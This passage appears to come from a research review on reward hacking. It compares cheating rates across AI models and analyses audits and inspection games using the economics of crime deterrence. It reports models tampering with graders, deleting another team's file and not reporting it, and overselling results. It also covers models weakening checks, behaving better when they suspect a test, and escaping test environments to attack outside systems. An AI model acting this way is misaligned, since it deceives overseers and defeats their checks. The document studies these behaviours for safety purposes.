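In the two-quality example of Wang and Huang's model, the designers would do best to stop measuring the first quality, because total effort is fixed and a partial evaluation can only misdirect it. But real rewards also increase effort or skill. Measuring one quality is worthwhile if it raises total effort by more than a ninth when λ is 0.5, or more than doubles it when λ is 1. A partial measure is therefore worth using on an AI system that would otherwise do little, and harder to justify on one that already does the job reasonably well.

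Developers can leave a quality out of the reward, or give it a small weight, and rely on habits the model already has. This is the AI counterpart of paying the contractor a fixed wage. The case for it is strongest when the unmeasured quality is essential and competes with the measured one. The medical model may be an example, since judges without the rubric mostly preferred the answers it gave before the training.

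Developers can also stop optimising sooner. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that pursuing an incomplete list of goals eventually leaves people worse off than when they started if resources are limited, trade-offs become steadily less worthwhile, and some neglected quality can fall far enough. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the system maximises, total value eventually falls below its starting level, though it rises at first when the two are revenue and engagement quality. If designers can measure only a few qualities, they should choose those that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and revise the list as conditions change.

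Changing the measure can work better than dropping it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares a reward for covering the rubric with one that favours necessary and factually correct content. The second reward produced answers that scored 2.64 points higher for conciseness and 0.76 points higher for factual correctness on a seven-point scale, and were no less complete.

How a reward combines its criteria also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that when the reward is a weighted sum, a model learns to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Judged on separate criteria written by physicians, its answers were less appropriate after training than before. Grouping the criteria so that the important ones had to be met together reversed this decline without measuring anything new.

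## How often AI systems take the exploit

In 2026, researchers found that leading AI models cheated at rates ranging from 0.8% of runs to about 80% of attempts. The models had finished training and gained nothing by cheating, so the figures describe tendencies they already had before the tests. The figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 30 honestly and gets another 10 approved by cheating. Successful cheating then accounts for 10% of all its attempts, 25% of its approved work and 14% of the tasks it did not solve honestly. Counting failed attempts to cheat as well would give higher rates.

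### Twenty models on ordinary tasks

The newest comparison, and one of the widest, is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December. Its section on reward hacking covers 20 models. Each model works as an agent in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

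| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's count of exploits covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This would pass a check that measured only free space, so it falls in a blind spot even though the agent didn't tamper with the scorer.

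The order of the leading models is uncertain, because the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the leaders and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different habits. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs whatever the task. The first model cheats reliably, and training can strengthen that kind of habit.

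Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Cheating on security tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, while keeping their hacking within set limits. AISI counted any attempt to reach the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule as cheating, whether or not it worked. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

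*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often five models cheated, over 475 runs each: 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Even if every run were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 to 3 points. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring rates may not be.

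AISI used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thinks some of these cases may be genuine misunderstandings. The models' written reasoning often left out the cheating too, though in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. By contrast, Rogero quotes a finding from Thaman's benchmark that 72% of reward hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The results may differ partly because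 of how much reasoning the models wrote down. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, decides for itself how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning before the actions that AISI classified as cheating.

A larger study of security tasks, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found far more cheating. It ran 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Only one model never cheated. Many cheats were simple, such as looking up a published solution.

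Kouremetis contrasts this with earlier audits of Cybench, a well-known security benchmark. NIST's audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Only the second figure is a share of successful runs, as the 37.1% is. NIST also used data it had collected for other purposes. People confirmed each case that NIST's AI review tool flagged, but NIST warns that the tool could have missed others and that NIST's figures are not absolute claims about any model.

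### METR's evaluations

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported the highest rate of the year. In a report on February and March 2026, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. According to Rogero, the model tried various elaborate ways to get the grading criteria. Like AISI's figure, this one counts attempts, and it covers one set of tasks that METR was still developing.

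In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate the length of tasks a model can complete. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it found a way to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the results were not a robust measure of what Sol could do. On AISI's security tasks, Sol had the second-highest cheating rate of the five models, though the differences between it and the other two OpenAI models could be due to chance.

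METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents that combine deception with overreach, meaning that the agent exceeded its permissions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 incidents. The list has no denominator and omits many of the cheating attempts METR found, so it indicates how bad the behaviour gets but not how common it is.

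### Real coding sessions

Cheating also happens outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people's real sessions with coding agents. It looked for "overselling" (lying about how well a task went) and "monitor evasion" (weakening the processes that check the agent's work). Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential behaviour.

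At that rate, someone who runs 50 sessions should expect about one severe case. The 2% isn't comparable to Gray Swan's percentages, because Transluce was mostly counting false reports and weakened checks. Ordinary sessions also have no planted opportunity to cheat, so a model may have behaved well in many of them because there was nothing to exploit.

### Do abler models cheat more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming problems with a faulty test that they can pass only by using a forbidden trick. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more on it, with Claude models as the exception. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, also found more cheating among more capable models, with GPT models as the exception. In part of Cursor's audit, an AI auditor read 731 runs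 by a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of software repairs and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. *SpecBench*, however, found less reward hacking in more capable models.

| Source | What it counts | Abler models cheat |
|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passing a test that no honest solution can pass | More, except Claude models |
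| Cursor | Retrieving a known fix | More, except GPT models |
| *SpecBench* | Doing better on visible tests than on held-out ones | Less |
| AISI | Attempting something forbidden or out of scope | No clear trend |
| Thaman | Using exploits in multi-step computer tasks | Varies by model |

Task difficulty alone could produce a disagreement like this. For example, a stronger model than the one at the start of the section might solve 80 of the 100 tasks honestly and cheat successfully on 6 of the remaining 20.

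| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating as a share of all attempts | 10% | 6% |
| Cheating as a share of approved work | 25% | 7% |
| Cheating as a share of tasks it could not solve | 14% | 30% |

The stronger model cheats less often overall because it seldom gets stuck, but when it is stuck it is twice as likely to cheat as the weaker model. *ImpossibleBench* measures something close to the last row, since no model can solve its tasks honestly. A benchmark of solvable tasks would be closer to the first row and could show the opposite trend with the same two models.

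The measured rate of reward hacking also depends on how it is defined. Most of what *SpecBench* catches is badly integrated programs. More skilled models write fewer of these, so the measured rate would fall with skill even if models stayed equally willing to cheat. Counting only successful exploits makes the rate rise with skill, because a more capable model will succeed at more of the exploits it tries.

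AI graders can distort the trend in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose more capable models cheat in 15% of runs and weaker ones in 10%, but the grader catches only 60% of the more capable models' cheating, because it is subtler, and 90% of the weaker models'. The measured rate would be 9% for both. A very low rate, such as Astra's 0.8%, implies that the grader raised few false alarms on that model's runs, but the grader may still have missed many cheats.

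Researchers can count exploits without relying on a grader by planting ones that a program can detect automatically, as Roth and colleagues did with puzzle games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies this method to a leading benchmark of coding and other command-line tasks. The method counts the planted exploits reliably but provides little information about any others the models might find.

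AISI explains the lack of a trend by saying that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, and that raw capability is only one factor. Gray Swan's results fit this, since models from the same developer often score alike. But the exceptions are Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* and GPT models in Cursor's audit, so a developer's models don't seem to have a fixed tendency across benchmarks.

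### Harder tasks and blocked routes

Thaman found that models cheat more on harder tasks, and Rogero notes that METR found similar results in 2026. Merely seeing others fail can also increase cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports an experiment in which an error in the tests made honest success impossible. No agent cheated when the record of its teammates' work was empty, but 14% did when the record held six honest failures.

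Models can also persist in cheating when a task is impossible. AISI once misconfigured a security task, which made it unsolvable. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Blocking one exploit often leads a model to try another. When the Qwen Team blocked some commands that could retrieve published fixes, its agents tried others. The most serious case was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked outside systems, apparently to get answers to a security benchmark.

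Most of the sources Rogero reviews agree that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces cheating. Once the easy cheats are blocked, those that remain are bound to be more elaborate, even if there are no more of them than before, so this doesn't show that blocking easy routes makes things worse overall. The developer has fewer cases to deal with, but a larger share of them may be serious.

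### Instructions not to cheat

In June 2025, METR tried telling models not to take the exploit. The results became a standard example of how little such a request can achieve, though the models tested are now well out of date.

| What the prompt added | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
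| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which is consistent with METR having run each prompt 20 times. With so few attempts, none of the differences means much, and they don't show that asking for intended methods makes a model cheat more. But cheating remained very common with every prompt.

More detailed instructions worked better when Kouremetis compared the ordinary prompt with two others in 2026. One told models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the solution. The other, stricter prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating.

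Four models cheated more under the strict prompt, which told them not to cheat. Each model attempted each of the 23 tasks only once under each prompt, so a single extra case raises its rate by more than 4 percentage points. The higher rates are therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the change in method under the strict prompt, where cheating shifted from web searches towards the systems running the test.

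The strict prompt may have succeeded where METR's requests failed because it listed forbidden behaviours, although the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is loose. AISI found that models often describe their cheating as allowed, and a list removes some of that ambiguity. The threat of failure also gives a model that is trying to pass a reason to comply. But a list can cover only what its writer anticipated, and Efroni designed the new benchmark partly to test whether prompts also prevent exploits they don't mention.

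### A colleague's accepted shortcut

The largest effect in this literature comes from showing an agent that someone else got away with cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, published in November 2026 by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, reports the 17 experiments with deliberately faulty tests described earlier, which involved 20,111 agents.

Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of what each member had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

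The contrast exaggerates the effect somewhat. These cheats came from live teammates, so an agent that saw one was probably in a team, or working on a problem, where cheating was already likely. In the first round, before anyone had seen anything, 33% of the agents had cheated. In a cleaner comparison, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
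|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna started at 44% in teams, although it cheated 7% of the time alone. Vaid traced the high starting rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents received an empty record without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The instructions forbade the cheat in both cases. The sentence added only the information that cheating would work, which is the same information that makes an exploit profitable in the calculations of expected reward.

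A teammate's cheat could spread because it signals permission or because it supplies a working method, and the experiments support both explanations. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This suggests that permission matters, but it can't explain the large amount of copying that remained. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat, nearly always after seeing the word "rejected" beside the example.

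Warnings from honest agents helped more, but how much depended on when they came. In one experiment with a single cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A developer who wants to stop cheating from spreading therefore has to remove the example from view, or at least make sure the warning comes before the cheat passes the tests.

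The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, against 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%). Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours, with one planted cheater and no labels. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The result depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

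Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, because the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Being told of a test

A model that cheats less when it recognises a test will look more honest to its testers than it is in use. Until late 2026, there was little sign that telling a model about a test made much difference to cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported evidence that it did. The experiment used a honeypot, an environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and added one line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

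| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The result covers one environment, and peralice chose the line because it had looked most telling in earlier work. Peralice describes the post as very tentative, after a couple of days' research, and withdrew its original title, which called the model paranoid. The line may also have hinted at what the testers wanted. Either way, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it had reason to think someone was examining its behaviour, while its predecessor hardly changed.

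The post also reports less favourable results for Fable 5.2. On a set of honeypots still in development, the model cheated about 10% of the time on average, with most of the cases in two environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time, though the two tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. When peralice skimmed the cases the grader had flagged, they looked like false alarms because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the descriptions gave numbers slightly different from those in the code, enough to change what the solution was doing.

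As a control, peralice used a public task whose grader had real, unplanted flaws, and Fable 5.2 exploited them. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that its big improvement is limited to certain situations it can distinguish from others.

Anthropic's audits also suggest that recognising tests affects its models' choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the report that accompanied Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence its actions. The score was high enough to connect the recognition with a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema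 points out that Anthropic says little about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured cheating rate.

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning come closer to measuring how awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers deleted passages in which a model noted that it was being tested. It became less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. Both effects were partial, perhaps because deleting a written remark does not remove everything the model has worked out.

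*AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study that placed honeypots in real software projects, found that models typically misbehave less when they recognise a test, but that some misbehaved anyway. Recognising a test can also make cheating possible. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

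### How recognition can change a ranking

Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs when it believes a task is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 80% of its tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 2.8%. A second model cheats in 5% of runs whether or not it suspects a test, so testers will measure 5%. The first model scores better, but it cheats twice as often as the second in ordinary use, where nothing makes it suspect a test.

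The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table could reflect honest habits, skill at recognising tests, or both. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but a model could still notice that a situation looks staged. Testers could run the same scenarios with and without a line like peralice's. If adding the line lowered the rate a lot, that would suggest the ordinary rate also depends on what the model suspects. An unchanged rate would be harder to interpret, because the model might behave the same way in tests and in use, or it might have recognised the test before anyone mentioned it.

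Records of ordinary use, like those Transluce studied, largely avoid this problem because the people in them really wanted the work done. But the records don't show how many opportunities the model had to cheat. A model that cheated in 2% of real sessions might have passed up hundreds of chances or taken nearly every one.

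## Audits that sometimes miss and sometimes accuse wrongly

A developer who can't examine every output closely can still audit some of them and penalise any exploits found. Audits are more thorough than the ordinary evaluation but take more resources. They will still miss some exploits and wrongly flag some honest work, so the developer has to know how much auditing, and at what accuracy, is enough to make honesty the better strategy for the AI system.

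Economists have asked the same question about crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if it is worth more on average, after allowing for the risk of punishment, than anything else the person could do with the same time and effort. Becker hoped to explain crime this way without special theories of criminal character. The approach suits reinforcement learning well because training strengthens whatever earns more reward, regardless of what inside the model produced it.

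### How much auditing is enough

Suppose an exploit earns more reward than honest work before any audit. The developer audits a random share of outputs and subtracts a penalty from each one that the audit flags. On average, an exploit loses the audit rate times the detection rate times the penalty. Honest work also loses something, because the audit flags some good outputs, and its average loss is the audit rate times the false alarm rate times the penalty. Honesty pays when the difference between these losses is larger than the gain:

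audit rate × (detection rate − false alarm rate) × penalty > gain from the exploit

The term in brackets is the audit's J, the index derived earlier for evaluators. A missed exploit is a false positive, since the audit has approved bad work, and a false alarm is a false negative. The detection rate is therefore 1 minus the false positive rate, and subtracting the false alarm rate from it gives J.

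If the exploit gains 0.2, the penalty is 1, and the audit detects 70% of exploits with 10% false alarms, J is 0.6 and the developer must audit more than a third of outputs to make honesty more rewarding. If detection drops to 30%, J is 0.2, and even auditing every output only makes the exploit and honesty equally rewarding. The table also includes two groups of human reviewers from the studies described earlier. These reviewers were looking for mistakes, not exploits, so their rows only illustrate what that level of accuracy would require.

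| Audit | Detection | False alarms | J | Share of outputs to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 70% | 10% | 0.60 | More than 33% |
| Experts checking assessments of teaching | 44% | 10% | 0.34 | More than 59% |
| Programmers checking assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.23 | More than 87% |
| Second example | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | All, for a tie |

A heavier penalty reduces the auditing required. With a penalty of 2, the first audit has to cover only a sixth of outputs. Becker argued that if offenders respond only to the average punishment, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely hard, because police and courts cost money while a fine mostly moves it from one person to another. He noted that some countries had come close to this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is so severe.

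The false alarm rate in the condition must include honest mistakes as well as correct solutions. Suppose the audit flags 70% of exploits, 10% of correct solutions and 50% of honest mistakes. If a model solves 90% of its tasks, the audit flags 14% of its honest attempts, and the developer has to audit about 36% of outputs. If it solves only 30%, the audit flags 38% of its honest attempts, and the required share rises to 63%. An audit that flags many honest mistakes is therefore weakest on hard tasks, where models cheat most. The developer can reduce this problem by penalising only clear signs of an exploit, such as an altered test file, and giving ordinary mistakes no reward but no penalty.

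### Why false accusations weaken an audit

A developer might accept a high false alarm rate in order to catch more exploits. Under the condition above, this is worthwhile only if detection rises by more than false alarms do. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) traces the point to a 1986 article by the economist Ivan Png. In the paper's example, a court convicts half of all offenders and fines them $50, so an offence costs $25 on average and deters anyone who would gain less than that. If the court also convicts 10% of innocent people, obeying the law costs $5 on average. The difference is now $20, so people who would gain between $20 and $25 are no longer deterred. Acquitting another 10% of all offenders instead would have the same effect.

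Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that this is wrong for mistakes of identity, where a crime happened but the court blames the wrong person. Offenders can also be blamed for crimes other people committed, so they bear the extra $5 just as innocent people do, and the difference stays at $25. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. If that lowers the chance of convicting the real offender from 50% to 40%, the difference is $20 again.

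Most false alarms about an AI system's work are like a mistaken speeding ticket, because the audit reports an offence that never happened. When several agents share a workspace, an audit could also make a mistake of identity by finding a tampered test file but penalising the wrong agent. Garoupa and Rizzolli's reply applies there too, since the agent that tampered with the file keeps its reward.

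With people, false accusations can do more damage than missed offences. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) ran two experiments in which participants could steal from one another, and varied both kinds of error. Both weakened deterrence, but wrongful punishment weakened it more. Their explanation is that an innocent person has less money than a successful thief, so the same fine hurts the innocent person more if people are risk-averse. A training algorithm that maximises average reward is not risk-averse, so the two errors should count equally in training. However, false alarms also make every honest attempt less rewarding, which can push a model towards declining tasks it could have done.

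### Auditing suspicious outputs more often

*The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence*, a working paper, raises a different objection to Png's result, which is that people who obey the law are less likely to end up in court at all. Developers can make use of this by auditing suspicious outputs more often than others. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, give the condition for such targeted audits. Leaving out a factor for accidental failures, it is:

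(share of exploits audited × detection rate − share of honest work audited × false alarm rate) × penalty > gain

Suppose the developer audits half of the exploits but only 10% of the honest work, with the same 70% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate. The left side is then 0.34, well above the gain of 0.2. If one output in ten is an exploit, the developer audits 14% of all outputs, while random auditing would have to cover more than 33% to exceed the gain.

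The saving depends on recognising suspicious outputs. An exploit that looks like honest work gets audited only 10% of the time, so the left side falls to 0.06 and the model gains by using the exploit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose combining the two methods. A cheap auditor screens every answer, and a more expensive judge reviews all the answers it flags plus a random sample of the rest, drawn after the answers and flags are fixed. If the sample exposes a wrong answer that the auditor let through, the developer can penalise both the model that wrote it and the auditor, so the auditor doesn't gain by leaving wrong answers unflagged.

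### When the auditor responds to incentives

So far, the developer has chosen a fixed audit rate. But the auditor may also be a model in training, or a team with other work to do, and will then audit only when it is worth the effort. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

The game between the auditor and the other player has no stable pair of fixed choices. If the auditor checks everything, the other player does best to be honest. If the other player is always honest, checking wastes effort, so the auditor does best to stop. The other player then gains by cheating, which gives the auditor a reason to check again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

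Agarwal and colleagues model AI training this way. A solver produces answers, and an auditor decides which ones to send for a closer check. In the simplest version, the check is always right. Take these values:

- The auditor earns 1 for catching a dishonest answer.
- Each audit costs the auditor 0.2.
- Auditing an honest answer costs it a further 0.5.
- The solver gains 0.3 from a dishonest answer.
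- The solver's reward is 1 lower when an audit catches it. This is the penalty gap.

Auditing a dishonest answer leaves the auditor 0.8 better off, and auditing an honest one leaves it 0.7 worse off. These balance when the solver is honest about 53% of the time:

honesty rate = (catch reward − audit cost) ÷ (catch reward + false alarm cost) = 0.8 ÷ 1.5

The solver's choice depends on the risk of an audit. Dishonesty gains 0.3 and loses 1 whenever an audit follows, so the solver is indifferent when the auditor checks 30% of answers:

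audit rate = exploit gain ÷ penalty gap = 0.3 ÷ 1

The solver's honesty depends on the auditor's rewards, and the audit rate depends on the solver's. The table works out some changes.

| Change | Solver honest | Answers audited | Answers dishonest and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 30% | 33% |
| Penalty gap doubled | 53% | 15% | 40% |
| Catch reward doubled | 72% | 30% | 20% |
| Audit cost halved | 60% | 30% | 28% |
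| Check detects 70%, with 10% false alarms | 39% | 50% | 40% |

Doubling the penalty gap doesn't make the solver more honest. At first the solver cheats less because dishonesty has become less attractive, but the auditor then finds little to catch and audits less. The auditor keeps cutting back until the audit rate has halved and dishonesty is exactly as attractive as before. The auditor has saved effort, and more dishonest answers get through. Agarwal and colleagues cite the political scientist George Tsebelis's 1990 article "Penalty has no impact on crime".

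Rewarding the auditor more for each catch increases honesty, because auditing stays worthwhile even when dishonest answers are rarer. Making the check less accurate lowers honesty, even though the auditor checks more answers. A less accurate check misses more of the dishonest answers the auditor examines, so the auditor must expect more dishonesty before auditing is worthwhile.

These figures describe an equilibrium at which models in training may never settle. Each model adjusts gradually to the other's current behaviour, so honesty and auditing can keep rising and falling in turn. Agarwal and colleagues note that training generally does not converge to the mixed equilibrium. A real auditor might also permanently stop checking long before the solver reached the predicted level of honesty.

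### Changing the rewards during training

Developers would ideally get honest answers with no need for audits, but that outcome is not an equilibrium of this game. Agarwal and colleagues try to keep the models near it by adjusting the rewards before either one drifts too far.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model, in both roles. The solver wrote a Python program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote a single test meant to expose a bug, or declined to object. A controller program repeatedly picked one of eight sets of rewards, trained the solver and then the auditor for 75 steps each, and measured the outcome on tasks not used in training. It favoured sets that had recently worked well but still tried those whose effects were uncertain. A correct answer that the auditor left alone scored 1, a wrong answer it caught scored 0.5, a declined task 0.1, a false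 alarm −0.3 and a wrong answer it missed −1.

The experiment counted hallucinations, which here means wrong programs as a share of all outputs. Before training, the share was 61.9%.

| Training method | Wrong programs on 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards for right or wrong answers | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

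The result with changing rewards is 52% lower than the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of recent contest problems, the share was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the model trained on fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

The solver achieved most of this by declining tasks, and it tended to decline those it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the held-out tasks it would have declined and on 58% of all the held-out tasks. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 99% and 85%. The untrained model produced wrong programs on 85.25% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so the trained model seems to have become much better at recognising problems it couldn't solve but hardly any better at solving them. It also solved fewer overall than the model with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, because it attempted fewer. How much to reward a model for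 declining is a question about scoring rules, separate from the audit.

The run with fixed default rewards is the study's closest test of the inspection game. By just over halfway through training, the auditor was declining to object 99.7% of the time, and wrong programs went unchallenged. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved during training, so the auditor had too little to gain from checking. This may be only part of the explanation, since about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out tasks were still wrong at the end. Writing a test that exposes a real bug is hard for a small model, and an auditor that seldom succeeds gains little by trying, even when bugs are common.

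The researchers ran each method once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The controller also depended on reliable tests to measure each outcome. If those tests missed an exploit, the controller would count it as a success and keep choosing the rewards that led to it.

### Committing to an audit rate

In the solver-auditor game, a developer who fixed the audit rate at 31% and never lowered it would always make honesty the solver's better choice. Without that commitment, the auditor was free to stop, so the solver was honest only 53% of the time at nearly the same audit rate. A program can pick outputs to audit at random and ignore how few exploits past audits have found, so this commitment should be easier to keep in AI training than in a police force, provided someone keeps paying for the audits.

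In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study how best to make such a commitment. They consider a large group of people who apply for benefits or loans and may misstate their circumstances. The organisation announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim. If the applicants could then behave in several ways, the analysis assumes the one worst for the organisation.

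In one example, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim caught by an audit is 4. A person entitled to the low payment gets 1 by telling the truth and, on average, 2 − (4 × audit rate) by lying. The two are equal at an audit rate of 25%. Under the worst-case assumption that everyone who is indifferent lies, the organisation has to audit more than 25% of high claims. It never has to audit low claims, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

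There is no exactly best policy in this example. Any rate above 25% works, but a slightly lower one that is still above 25% costs less. Das and colleagues prove that a policy as close to the best as anyone wants always exists, and that a computer can find it quickly, in time that grows with the square of the number of kinds of claim. They also prove two results about what would improve a policy:

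- Waiting to see how many people make each claim before setting the audit rates gives no advantage, as long as no single applicant can noticeably change those numbers.
- Heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help the organisation.

The second result looks like the opposite of what happened in the inspection game. The results differ because this organisation has committed itself to an auditing policy, so it doesn't audit less when lying falls.

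The results depend on the generous assumptions that every audit uncovers the truth and that the penalty is never smaller than the payment, so anyone certain of an audit would tell the truth. In the example, if audits detected only 70% of false claims, the organisation would have to audit more than 36% of high claims. If they detected 25% or fewer, auditing every claim would not be enough. The result on waiting is also harder to apply to AI training because one model may write every output, so a change in its behaviour can shift all the numbers at once.

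The idea of auditing only the claims that bring more reward does apply to AI models. If a model gets more reward for reporting that a task is finished than for admitting failure, auditing admissions accomplishes little, so the developer can spend the whole audit budget on reports of success.

### Misconduct an audit cannot see

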